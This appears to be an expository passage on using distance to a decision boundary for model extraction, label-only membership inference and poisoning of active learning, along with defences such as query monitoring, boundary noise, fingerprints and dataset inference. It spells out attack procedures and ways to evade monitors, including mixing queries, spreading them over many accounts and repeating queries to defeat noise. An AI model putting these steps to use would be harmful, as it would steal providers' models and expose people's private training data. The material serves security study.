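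Training on the unlabelled pool may help more than choosing carefully from it. WAAL, which uses the unlabelled samples in training as well as selection, averaged 98.9% over the budget on MNIST in Zhan and colleagues' comparison, against 97.3% for the probability margin and 96.8% for the attack-based method. On Fashion-MNIST it beat the probability margin by 2.8 points. Zhan and colleagues also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which training methods that learn from unlabelled data gave much of the benefit usually credited to active learning.

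## How can an attacker use the same signal to copy a model?

Many companies let customers send inputs to a model and receive its answers, but keep the model secret. *Model extraction* means training a copy from those answers. The attacker has a pool of unlabelled inputs and pays for each answer, so choosing which inputs to send is an active learning problem with the secret model as the oracle. In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to choose the inputs. Their copies matched the original slightly more often than copies trained on randomly chosen images. Sending more images helped much more, as did sending images of the right kind.

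The secret model is called the *victim model*, and the copy is called the *substitute model*. The usual measure of success is *agreement*, the share of test inputs on which the two predict the same class. Repeating the victim's mistakes raises the copy's agreement but lowers its accuracy. According to *PRADA* (2018), attackers want a copy mainly to reproduce the victim's predictions or to compute adversarial examples that also fool the victim. They want to send few queries, because queries cost money and can reveal the attack.

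### The victim as the oracle

Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat model extraction as a form of active learning in which the learner generates its own inputs, since the target model returns a label for any input.

A victim model is also a more consistent oracle than a person. It normally returns the same class for the same input, and because the attacker wants to copy its behaviour, even its mistakes count as correct labels. If the substitute can represent the victim exactly, the labels contain no noise, so η is zero and the lower bound of $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels no longer limits the saving.

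An attacker can find the boundary of the linear classifier with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$ in about 40 queries. The attacker sends $(0, 0)$ and $(3, 4)$ and gets different classes back, so the boundary crosses the segment between them. A 20-step binary search along that segment locates the crossing at $(0.6, 0.8)$ to within 0.000005. The same search between $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$ finds $(1.667, 0)$. Only one straight line passes through both points, so they determine the whole boundary, $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 5$. With $d$ input numbers, the attacker needs $d$ such points, or about $20d$ queries. The attacker can't learn the scale of the logits from labels alone, since multiplying all the logits by ten changes no label.

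In their experiments, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted most linear classifiers with $0.09 worth of Amazon queries, or 900 queries at the price they list of $0.0001 per prediction. For support vector machines with curved boundaries, their attack was 5 to 224 times as efficient as the earlier attack it modified.

No fixed number of points determines the boundary of a deep network, so the argument for querying near it relies mostly on experiments. Yu and colleagues suggest applying their theorem, which favours training samples near the ideal boundary, to model extraction. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer the boundary when the victim model returns only labels. It weights each input by how far its probability of belonging to class 1 is from one half, and with only labels that probability is always 0 or 1, so every input gets the same weight.

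### How ActiveThief works

DeepFool needs gradients, and a victim that returns only labels provides none. ActiveThief therefore runs DeepFool on the substitute, which the attacker owns:

1. Send a random set of images to the victim and record its labels.
2. Train the substitute on all the labels collected so far.
3. Run DeepFool against the substitute on every image not yet sent.
4. Send the images with the smallest perturbation norms to the victim.
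5. Go back to step 2, for ten rounds in the main experiments.

ActiveThief uses DFAL's ranking but sends the victim only the original images. It also leaves DFAL's adversarial copies out of the training set, so the substitute trains only on images that the victim has labelled.

Pal and colleagues wanted an attack that needs no data from the victim model's own field. They used one pool of 100,000 unlabeled ImageNet photographs, reduced in size, to copy image classifiers for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs (43 classes). The pool deliberately contained no handwritten digits. The victims returned only the predicted class, and each substitute had the same architecture as its victim.

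They also combined DFAL with *k-center*, the greedy form of core-set selection, which picks the images whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of the images already labelled. DFAL shortlists as many images as the whole query budget, and k-center picks each round's images from that shortlist.

The shortlist is a loose filter when the budget is large. With 30,000 queries, the attacker sets aside 6,000 for validation and uses 3,000 for the random start, which leaves 2,100 for each of the ten rounds. In the first round, DFAL keeps 30,000 of the 97,000 remaining images, nearly a third, so the final selection depends mostly on K-center.

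### How much the distance adds

The table gives the agreement on each victim's test set.

| Victim | Queries | Random | DFAL | K-center | DFAL with k-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 91.64% | 95.75% | 95.80% | 95.40% |
| MNIST | 30,000 | 97.36% | 97.80% | 97.95% | 98.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 63.75% | 62.49% | 64.20% | 61.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 76.82% | 77.00% | 78.26% | 78.36% |
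| Traffic signs | 10,000 | 67.72% | 72.71% | 70.89% | 70.79% |
| Traffic signs | 30,000 | 83.84% | 83.98% | 85.93% | 86.71% |

Pal and colleagues ran five budgets on each victim, which makes 15 experiments. The combined method did best in eight of them, k-center in five and DFAL alone in two. They take this as evidence for combining DFAL with k-center, but the number of wins doesn't show how small the differences are. Averaged over the 15 experiments, DFAL beat random selection by 1.3 points, while k-center and the combined method each beat it by 1.8, so adding DeepFool to k-center gained nothing on average.

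The paper doesn't report the spread between runs for any of these figures, and that spread may be larger than most of the gaps. In a text experiment in the same paper, which copied a classifier of film reviews, random selection reached 78.79% agreement with 15,000 queries but 74.70% with 20,000. More labels should not lower agreement by four points, so that drop is probably chance. Compared with it, DFAL's 0.18-point lead over random selection on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 queries is too small to be meaningful.

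*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same group, repeated the attacks on Fashion-MNIST with six budgets from 10,000 to 100,000 queries. The substitute's accuracy averaged 79.3% with k-center, 78.4% with the combined method, 76.6% with entropy selection, 74.8% with DFAL and 71.7% with random selection. Careful selection helped more on this dataset, but DFAL improved on random selection the least of the four methods.

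Other choices that an attacker makes matter far more than the distance. These are the 2020 results for CIFAR-10:

| Change to the attack | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Public photographs (120,000) instead of random noise (100,000) | 10.62% | 84.99% |
| 30,000 queries instead of 10,000, random selection | 63.75% | 76.82% |
| Scores instead of labels only, 10,000 queries | 64.20% | 77.29% |
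| DFAL with k-center instead of random selection, 30,000 queries | 76.82% | 78.36% |
| DFAL instead of random selection, 30,000 queries | 76.82% | 77.00% |

Random noise images fail as queries for copying a model because the victim gives nearly all of them the same label. Pal, Gupta and colleagues report in *Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF* that the CIFAR-10 victim classified 98.4% of the noise images as frogs. A substitute trained on these images learns almost nothing about the other nine classes.

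Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested the combined method again with a much smaller shortlist, only twice the number of images needed in each round. They copied three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels, using images from a text-to-image generator. With 10,000 queries, the method gained 3.3 to 5.2 points of agreement over random selection. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, the results ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 3.1. Oliynyk et al. suggest that a substitute trained on so few labels can't yet identify the valuable images, which is consistent with how uncertainty methods perform on small budgets in ordinary active learning.

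Part of those gains may again be due to chance. Against one victim model, random selection's agreement fell from 72.1% at 5,000 queries to 69.2% at 20,000, which made the active method look better at the larger budget.

The source of the images made a bigger difference than the method of selecting them. Against a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, 10,000 randomly chosen queries gave 73.4% agreement using generated images, 84.7% using photographs from a similar dataset called CINIC-10, and 91.0% using the victim's own training images. The active method raised agreement using generated images to 78.6%, still well below random selection with CINIC-10.

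The substitute's starting point can matter even more. Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, copied a classifier for 256 object categories using 10,000 queries that returned scores. A substitute that started from an ImageNet-trained network reached 78.1% accuracy, compared with the victim's 78.4%. The same architecture reached 20.1% when it started from random weights.

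### Do adversarial examples carry over to the victim?

A substitute with high agreement can still have a different decision boundary from the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues measured agreement separately on the victim's correct predictions and on its mistakes. When the victim was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a substitute trained on 45,000 of the original images reproduced 98.4% of the correct predictions but only 21.1% of the mistakes. Much of the agreement therefore comes from both networks being right, which doesn't require the substitute to have learned the victim's boundary.

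Adversarial examples test the boundary more directly. Pal and colleagues perturbed the victims' test images with the fast gradient sign method, using gradients from the substitute, and measured the share the victim misclassified. On MNIST, the share was 59.55% for a substitute trained on samples selected by DFAL and 49.77% for one trained on randomly selected samples. On CIFAR-10, DFAL did slightly worse than random selection (84.25% against 85.76%), and on traffic signs the two were nearly equal (93.83% against 93.41%).

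The MNIST result is the best evidence that selecting samples near the boundary gives the attacker a benefit that agreement doesn't measure. But it is a single result, and the combined method gained only 3.3 points over random selection in the same test.

The high rates on the colour images are due in large part to the size of the perturbation. An ε of 0.25 lets every colour value move by up to a quarter of its range, so the perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 13.9. The median norm of DeepFool's perturbations on a CIFAR-10 network was about 0.26. A change about 50 times as large can cross the boundary of almost any network, and some random noise of that size might fool the victim model too.

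When Oliynyk and colleagues used DeepFool to make the adversarial examples, only 0% to 16% fooled the victim model. They suspect that the perturbations are too small. DeepFool stops just past the substitute's boundary, so the victim misclassifies the image only if its boundary is at least as close in that direction. The attacker could lengthen the perturbations, but longer ones are easier to see and give a less precise estimate of where the boundary is.

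### Searching for the victim's own boundary

ActiveThief looks for images near the substitute's boundary, which may be far from the victim's. Other attacks construct inputs near a boundary and use the victim's answers to determine which side each input falls on.

An influential 2017 attack by Papernot and colleagues starts with a few samples similar to the victim's data. It moves them using the gradients of a substitute model, gets the victim's labels for the moved samples, and retrains the substitute on them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) groups together later attacks such as CloudLeak (2020) and BEST (2022) because they explicitly probe the victim's decision boundary. CloudLeak queries the victim with adversarial examples, and BEST uses high-entropy examples.

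Oliynyk and colleagues tested a DeepFool version of this idea. In each round, the attacker uses half of the queries on randomly chosen images and the other half on their DeepFool copies. The victim labels both, so the copies don't inherit wrong labels as they can in DFAL. The method reduced agreement in 9 of 15 experiments, and by 0.6 points on average over all 15. Each copy uses a full query, and its label may add less than the label of a new image would.

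The attacker can also measure the distance to the victim's boundary with no substitute at all. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, does this using only the victim's labels:

1. Start from an image that the victim puts in a different class, and halve the line from it to the original image until the point is next to the boundary.
2. Add many small random perturbations to that point, and query the victim with each result.
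3. Average the perturbations, counting those that keep the new class as positive and those that don't as negative. The average points roughly at a right angle to the boundary.
4. Take a step in that direction, and halve the line back toward the original image.
5. Repeat from step 2. The point on the boundary moves closer to the original each time.

The costly part is estimating the direction. If the boundary is flat near the point, a rough calculation for $n$ random perturbations in $d$ dimensions puts the cosine between the estimate and the true perpendicular at about

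$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{2n + \pi d}}.$$

For CIFAR-10, where $d$ is 3,072, 100 queries give a cosine of 0.14, 1,000 give 0.41, and about 4,800 give 0.71, which is an angle of 45 degrees. Measuring the distance for one image in ten steps of 1,000 queries each would take 10,000 queries. An attacker with 30,000 queries could either measure the distance for three images or label 30,000 images. The search makes more sense for attacks that need the distance of one particular image, such as some forms of membership inference.

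Recent label-only attacks avoid the search by generating inputs. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) describes a method that generates samples as close to the decision boundary as possible. It also keeps samples of the same class different from one another, which spreads them out along the boundary and addresses the problem DFAL has with choosing near-duplicates.

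### When the provider reveals the boundary

Some services explain a decision by giving a *counterfactual explanation*, a similar input that would have received a different outcome. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $3,000 higher. The closest such input lies just across the victim model's decision boundary, so a provider that returns it gives the customer a minimal perturbation computed on the real model.

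For a linear classifier, one counterfactual is enough to recover the boundary. In the earlier example, the closest counterfactual to $(3, 4)$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, or a point just beyond it. The difference between the two points is parallel to $w$, and the counterfactual is on the boundary, so together they determine the entire line. The label-only attack needed about 40 queries to find the same line.

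*DualCF* (2022) points out that a counterfactual explanation also shows which features matter most, since the method that generates it changes those first. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used such explanations to copy models trained on real-world datasets. The copies had high accuracy and high agreement with the originals, even with small query budgets.

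However, training on a distant query and its counterfactual can put the boundary in the wrong place. A classifier that separates $(3, 4)$ from $(0.6, 0.8)$ with the widest possible margin puts its boundary halfway between them, 2 units from the victim's. The attacker can fix this by sending the counterfactual back as a new query. This returns a second counterfactual just across the victim's boundary, and training on the two nearby points places the copy's boundary close to the victim's there.

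The best defence is probably to give less precise explanations. An explanation that uses rounded numbers, or goes farther past the boundary than necessary, reveals less about the boundary, but it also makes it less clear to the customer exactly what would change the decision.

### Choosing the images farthest from the boundary

In *INVERSENET*, Gong, Chen and colleagues instead choose the images *farthest* from the substitute's boundary. They use these to train an *inversion model*, which is meant to produce a typical image of a given class. They then send variations of the images it produces to the victim, because they expect them to look like the victim's training data.

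They rank images by DeepFool distance, including the procedure's 2% scaling, and treat a large distance as a sign of high confidence. Distance and confidence often differ, as the images with equal margins and different distances showed. Computing the substitute's confidence would take only one forward pass, but they don't report a comparison of rankings by distance and by confidence.

With 10,000 label-only queries, InverseNet reached 93.2% agreement on MNIST, 86.1% on traffic signs and 75.4% on CIFAR-10. The InverseNet paper reports that the method beat ActiveThief at every budget on all three datasets. But ActiveThief's own paper reports 95.80% on MNIST with the same number of queries, so the ranking on MNIST depends on the set-up.

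The reconstructed images may explain only a small part of InverseNet's success. When Gong and colleagues removed the queries that used these images, agreement fell by only about two points. Most of the queries use public images that k-center or the distance ranking selects.

### Withholding the scores

The simplest defence is to return only the predicted class, without scores. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this made the attack slower but didn't stop it. The copy reached 77.29% agreement with the original model after 10,000 queries with scores, and about the same agreement after 30,000 queries without them. Honest customers also lose the scores, which they may need to decide when to trust an answer.

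A provider can go further and sometimes return a wrong label. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested randomly wrong labels, the price of copying a linear classifier rose about 40-fold, from $0.09 to $3.65, which is still trivial. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that changed about 1% of a victim's labels, the most they thought a provider could accept. In most cases the substitute's performance fell by no more than one point.

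*Caliber* (2026) proposes degrading answers only for accounts the provider has flagged, by scrambling the scores and, at stronger settings, changing some labels. This spares honest customers as long as the provider flags the right accounts. The paper concedes that a provider can't reliably tell extraction from legitimate heavy use, since the two overlap in volume and in the kinds of input they send.

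### Watching the queries

*PRADA* tries to recognise an attack from the distances between a customer's queries. For each new query $x_i$ with predicted class $y_i$, it computes the distance to the nearest earlier query in the same class:

$$d_i = \min_{j < i,\; y_j = y_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2.$$

The distances between an honest customer's queries roughly follow a normal distribution. An attacker who sends perturbed copies creates many queries that are unusually close together, which changes the shape of the distribution. PRADA runs a standard normality test and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold, which Pal and colleagues set at 0.9.

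They found that PRADA stopped Papernot's attack after 210 queries on MNIST, 380 on CIFAR-10 and 710 on traffic signs, but didn't detect ActiveThief even after 30,000 queries. ActiveThief sends only ordinary photographs, so the distances between its queries look normal. The DeepFool perturbations never leave the attacker's computer. Gong and colleagues report that InverseNet also evades PRADA. *DiMEx* (2026), which describes an attack that uses an image generator, lists failure against natural-looking queries as PRADA's main limitation.

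VarDetect, the defence in the 2021 paper by Pal and colleagues, compares a customer's images with the victim's training data. It trains a network to compress each image to a short list of numbers, so that the training images land in one region and noisy versions of them in another. It then measures how far the customer's last 100 queries lie from the training images as a group, and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold.

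VarDetect catches ActiveThief because the attack queries the victim with photographs of arbitrary objects, which don't look like traffic signs or clothing. When VarDetect blocked suspicious accounts, the accuracy of a Fashion-MNIST substitute that used DFAL fell from 79.3% to 10.0%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. VarDetect worked less well against Papernot's attack, which starts from images like the victim's own. The substitute from that attack still reached 75.5%, compared with 84.7% without the defence.

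VarDetect's threshold is hard to set. At 0.5, it raised an alarm for all three main attacks and for no honest customer. At 0.25, the level at which it blocked accounts, it also flagged honest customers on two of the three datasets, because they sent images of related classes that the victim hadn't trained on. At 1.0, it missed the ActiveThief attacks on two datasets.

An attacker who knows about VarDetect can hide the attack among ordinary queries. On Fashion-MNIST, attackers escaped the 0.25 threshold when 5% of their queries belonged to the attack, but were caught at 15%. At 5%, sending 30,000 attack queries takes 600,000 queries in total, which would raise the bill from $3 to $60 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction.

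Attackers can also send the same kind of images as honest customers. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a monitor shouldn't flag images from the victim's own field, because it would then flag paying customers too. An attacker who has such images therefore runs less risk of detection and, as the CINIC-10 results showed, gets a better copy. *T2S* (2026) makes a similar point about defences that alter the answers to suspicious queries, which usually assume that attackers' queries look less like the training data than honest ones do.

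An attacker can also evade a monitor that tracks each account by using many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes extraction research as the technical foundation of distillation through many accounts. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to a report in The Next Web that month. The accusations are about training on the outputs of American models, and no public evidence appears to show that the companies chose queries by distance to a decision boundary.

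### Adding noise near the boundary

A provider can also protect the boundary by answering unreliably close to it. *Boundary differential privacy*, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this by adding a final layer to the model. According to *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), the layer first decides whether an input lies close to the boundary and, if it does, adds noise to the answer. This is meant to guarantee a limit on how precisely an attacker can locate the boundary.

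In the original experiments, the layer protected two-class models within a distance of 0.125 of the boundary. According to *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022), it returned the wrong class there 48% of the time. This disrupts the halving attack on a linear classifier, because once the search comes within that distance, each answer is almost as likely to be wrong as right, and the remaining halvings go in nearly random directions.

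There are several ways around this defence:

- The attacker can repeat a query. If the layer draws fresh noise each time, the right answer still comes back 52% of the time, and a majority vote over about 1,700 repeats is correct with 95% probability. Storing the first answer and returning it again prevents this. The 2023 survey reports that, without such storage, the layer fails against a later extraction attack.
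- The attacker can look for the noisy zone itself. Labels are reliable on both sides of it, and the boundary runs through the middle.
- The attacker can ignore the boundary and send many ordinary inputs. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) points out that, in the layer's own experiments, the extraction rate could come close to 90% with a large number of queries.

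Chandrasekaran and colleagues found the same weakness in a similar defence, which changes the model's answer depending on the input. It resisted active attacks that generate their own queries but not ordinary passive learning. They conclude that a provider might have to give up accuracy to prevent extraction.

For deep networks, the defence must also identify which inputs are near the boundary. The provider could run DeepFool on every query, but that would take a dozen or more gradient computations per answer. A bigger problem is that most inputs are near the boundary. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median distance found by the best attacks is about 0.09, so a zone of 0.125 would include more than half of all test images. The provider would then give nearly random answers to most honest customers.

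### Fingerprints near the boundary

An owner who can't prevent their model from being copied may still want to prove that it happened. IPGuard, which Cao, Jia and Gong published in 2021, does this with points near the model's decision boundary. The owner computes a set of these points and records the model's label for each, then sends the same points to a suspect model and counts how many labels match.

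The owner tests with points near the boundary because separately trained models usually agree elsewhere. Suppose an unrelated model has an even chance of matching the victim on each of 100 such points, and a stolen one matches on 95. The unrelated model would match on about 50, give or take 10, so the owner could easily tell them apart. On 100 clear photographs of cats and trucks, both might match on 99.

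*CITED* (2026) builds a signature on the same principle for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. It assumes that independently trained models have different boundaries, even with the same data and architecture. It also assumes that attackers prefer queries near the boundary, while honest customers mostly send inputs that the model classifies with high confidence. Its experiments on graph networks support the second assumption, but the image experiments don't. ActiveThief worked almost as well with random images, and InverseNet deliberately sends images far from the boundary.

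Fingerprints work best when the thief has taken the model's weights, because the stolen model then has nearly the same boundary. A substitute trained from queries is harder to identify. The low transfer rates for DeepFool examples suggest that the substitute's boundary differs from the victim's at the scale of a DeepFool perturbation. The substitute may therefore label a fingerprint point that close to the boundary differently from the victim, as an unrelated model would. Moving the points farther from the boundary makes the substitute more likely to match the victim, but it does the same for unrelated models, so the test is less able to tell them apart.

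A *watermark* is an alternative that doesn't depend on the boundary's natural position. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers. *T2S* aims to make such watermarks survive extraction. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that watermarks and fingerprints can only provide evidence after a theft.

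## What else can an attacker do with distance to the boundary?

An attacker can also use distance to the decision boundary to guess whether a sample was in the model's training set, because training samples often end up farther from the boundary than other samples. In active learning, if the learner always labels the samples nearest the boundary, anyone who can add samples to the pool can design some that will be chosen first.

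### Membership inference from labels alone

*Membership inference* means deciding whether a given sample was in a model's training set. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients' data to predict how they respond to a drug. An attacker who has a person's measurements and finds out that those measurements were in the training set learns that the person has cancer.

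Early membership inference attacks relied on the model's confidence, which is usually higher on training samples. A provider can block them by returning only the predicted class. Choquette-Choo and colleagues got around this by measuring distance to the boundary instead, as did Li and Zhang (2020) at about the same time in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*. For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance carries the same information as the confidence $p$, because it equals $|\ln(p/(1-p))| / \lVert w \rVert_2$. Both groups expected this relationship to hold roughly for deep networks.

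The attacker estimates the sample's distance with HopSkipJump, the search that needs only labels, and calls the sample a member if the distance exceeds a threshold. The two groups set the threshold differently:

- Choquette-Choo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and has similar data. The attacker trains a *shadow model* on some of that data and picks the threshold that best separates the shadow model's training samples from the rest.
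- Li and Zhang assume only query access. The attacker sends images of random pixels, which can't have been in the training set, and takes the threshold from their distances. With 100 such images, a wide range of thresholds worked about equally well.

The table gives the accuracy of Choquette-Choo and colleagues' attacks on a CIFAR-100 network trained on 30,000 images and an MNIST network trained on 1,000. Half of the samples they tested were training images, so guessing would score 50%.

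| Attack | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | 83.5% | 53.2% |
| Confidence scores | 88.1% | 55.7% |
| Boundary distance | 88.0% | 57.8% |
| Boundary distance and shifted images | 89.2% | 58.7% |

The *gap attack* labels every correctly classified sample a member of the training set. Its accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the model's training and test accuracy. Its score of 83.5% on CIFAR-100 therefore means that the network was 67 points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. Most of the distance attack's success came from this overfitting, and using distance added only 4.5 points to the gap attack's accuracy. On MNIST, training and test accuracy differed by 6.4 points, and the distance attack did only slightly better than guessing.

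Overfitting probably also explains why Mickisch and colleagues found about the same average distance for training and test images. Li and Zhang trained six networks on each of four image datasets, with training sets of different sizes. On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the average distance was 1.08 for training images and 0.11 for other images. They also estimated lower bounds on the distances, which differed much less between the two groups. On the same network, the average bound was 0.181 for training images and 0.091 for other images, and on another CIFAR-10 network the averages were almost equal (0.1036 and 0.1032). On one network trained on faces, the average bound was smaller for training images.

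### What a distance needs to be accurate enough

Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 queries per sample, which cost about $0.25, to match the confidence attack. With that many queries, HopSkipJump also did as well as the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had full access to the network. With fewer than 300 queries, adding random noise to the sample and counting how often the class changed worked better than HopSkipJump.

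Li and Zhang's results also levelled off at about 2,500 queries, but 131 were enough for a strong signal. With 131 queries, a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training image had a larger estimated distance than a randomly chosen non-training image 82% of the time.

Neither group used DeepFool, which needs gradients. An attacker who has the model's weights could run it. Errors in its distance estimates would probably matter little on a heavily overfitted network, where even random noise gives a usable estimate, but they would matter more when members and non-members lie at similar distances. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the usual version of HopSkipJump, which accepts any change of class, also missed the best distance for more than half of the samples. Searching toward every class first, then continuing with the nearest, fixed this for almost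 all of them.

### Why average accuracy overstates the risk

An attack with 88% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the people it flags as members. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks found nearly all members. An attack that does this with 88% accuracy on a balanced test must also flag about 24% of non-members. If only one candidate in ten is a member, then among 1,000 candidates the attack flags about 100 members and 216 non-members, so about two-thirds of the people it flags are not members.

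Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that attacks should be judged by how many members they find while wrongly flagging very few non-members, for example at most 0.1%. Most earlier attacks do badly on this measure. Their attack, LiRA, was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates, but it uses confidence scores rather than distance to the boundary. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), LiRA is still the main benchmark for new attacks.

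*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) also points out that an attack's precision depends on the share of members among the candidates. One published attack on CIFAR-100 had a precision of 97%, meaning that 97% of the samples it flagged were members, but that figure assumed that half of the candidates were members. With 10% members, the precision falls to 78%, and by the same calculation it would be about 25% with 1%.

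Distance attacks look especially weak by these standards. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured the highest precision each could reach while still finding more than 1% of the training members. HopSkipJump reached 64.5% and QEBA, another label-only search, 71.4%, each with about 6,000 queries per sample. Northeastern University's *Chameleon* describes existing label-only attacks as ineffective, and makes the model leak more membership information by letting the attacker poison the training data.

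### Comparing each sample with itself

Using a single distance threshold to infer which samples were in the training set can misclassify some of them, because samples differ in how far they lie from the boundary even without training. Suppose image A lies 0.3 from the boundary if the model trained on it and 0.2 if not, while image B lies at 0.6 or 0.5. If the model trained on A but not B, their distances are 0.3 and 0.5, so any threshold that classifies A as a member also classifies B as one. Comparing each image's distance with what it would have been without training on that image gives the right answer for both.

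Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, built their DHAttack on this comparison:

1. Send a reference dataset to the target model and record its labels.
2. Train several shadow models on these labels, leaving out the samples under investigation.
3. Move each of those samples toward an all-white image in equal steps, and record where each shadow model's prediction changes.
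4. Fit a normal distribution to the recorded distances.
5. Measure the same distance on the target model. If it is larger than most of the distribution, call the sample a member.

DHAttack measures distance in one fixed direction, which takes 5 to 30 queries. This doesn't give the shortest distance to the boundary, but the attack only needs the same measurement on every model. It moves along the line in equal steps because binary search can fail, as it can in FVAAL. In some cases, DHAttack found more than ten times as many training-set members as any earlier label-only attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The reference dataset requires another 20,000 queries, but only once.

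Peng and colleagues also adjust for each sample, but need only one query per sample. The attacker trains surrogate models on similar data and uses them to perturb the sample just enough that a model not trained on it should misclassify it. If the target model still predicts the right class, the attacker concludes that the sample was in the training data. This reached 96.2% precision in the CIFAR-10 test. The surrogate models needed 25,000 images from the same distribution as the training data, and comparable data may be hard to get for something like medical records.

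*LoMime* (2026) combines membership inference with model extraction. The attacker first copies the target model using its output labels, then tests any number of samples on the copy without querying the target again. On three datasets of purchases, locations and hospital records, this was within one point of the accuracy of attacking the target directly. The attacker has the copy's weights and so could run DeepFool on it, but the distances would be to the copy's boundary.

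Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. *XposedMIA* estimates a sample's distance from the explanation that a provider returns with the prediction, which is a counterfactual or a simple linear model fitted around the sample. The attacker first needs about 30 to 100 samples whose membership is known, to set the threshold and to learn whether members lie farther from the boundary or closer to it. After that, one query per sample gave success rates of up to 0.95. That figure is again a best case, and an average success rate doesn't measure how well the attack works at low false-positive rates.

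Distance is still used as a baseline for newer attacks. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026), for example, uses a fixed-direction distance modelled on DHAttack as its label-only baseline. Label-only attacks on language models have mostly used other measures, because the model's answer is text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes methods that measure how similar in meaning the model's output is to the sample.

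### Defences against membership inference

Hiding or altering the scores doesn't protect a model from distance attacks. MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to the scores without changing the predicted class, reduced the accuracy of the confidence attack on MNIST to 50%, no better than guessing. The distance attack's accuracy stayed at 57.8%.

Reducing overfitting works better. In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' experiments, two methods consistently reduced the leak. One was strong ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. The other was *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training to limit how much any single sample can affect the result. Both made the network less accurate, and Li and Zhang found the same trade-off.

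Differential privacy guarantees, roughly, that adding or removing one training sample changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Choquette-Choo and colleagues had to allow an ε above 100 to keep their networks about as accurate as undefended ones. The factor is then more than $10^{43}$, so the guarantee excludes almost nothing.

The best compromise found was to fine-tune a network pretrained on other data, using differential privacy. Retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network also reduced every attack to the level of the gap attack.

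Training on modified copies of images can make it easier to tell which images a network was trained on. Training a CIFAR-10 network on images shifted by up to five pixels raised its test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the distance attack. But it strengthened an attack that sent the network shifted copies of an image and counted how many it classified correctly, because the network had learned to classify exactly those copies. DFAL also trains on modified copies of its samples, so it might create a similar leak, though these experiments didn't include it.

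### Proving that a model learned from one's data

*Dataset Inference* (2021) adapts membership inference for defense, letting the owner of a dataset test whether a suspect model learned from their private data. The owner measures the suspect model's margins, or distances to the decision boundary, on the private training samples and on fresh samples from the same distribution. If the average margin is larger on the private samples by more than some threshold, the owner concludes that the model was stolen.

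The owner has an easier task than an attacker because the owner can average over thousands of samples. Suppose training raises a sample's expected margin by a tenth of a standard deviation. The best guess about whether a single sample was used in training is then right only 52% of the time. With 5,000 private and 5,000 fresh samples, the difference between the average margins is five times its standard error, which would almost never happen by chance.

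*Dataset Inference* proves this argument for a simplified linear model: an attacker who tests one sample can do no better than guessing at random, while an owner with a whole dataset can decide with high confidence. The proof doesn't depend on overfitting. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) explains that for deep networks, the owner instead computes a list of distances for each sample and tests whether the two groups differ.

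The comparison is fair only if the fresh samples are as easy to classify as the private ones. An owner who kept the clearest photographs for training would find larger margins on them in almost any competent model, including an innocent competitor's. Testing independently trained models first would expose this problem.

### Building samples that rank first

An attacker can use active learning to get images into the training set, because outsiders often supply the pool. For example, a website might retrain its filter on images that users upload. An attacker who knows the network's weights can run DeepFool on an image to find where its class changes, then alter the image so that it lies just short of that point. DFAL selects the images closest to the boundary, so ten such images could fill a batch of ten.

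This is an inference from how DFAL works. The main experiments on attacking active learning tested attacks on uncertainty scores that take less compute, such as the probability margin and entropy, rather than on DeepFool's ranking.

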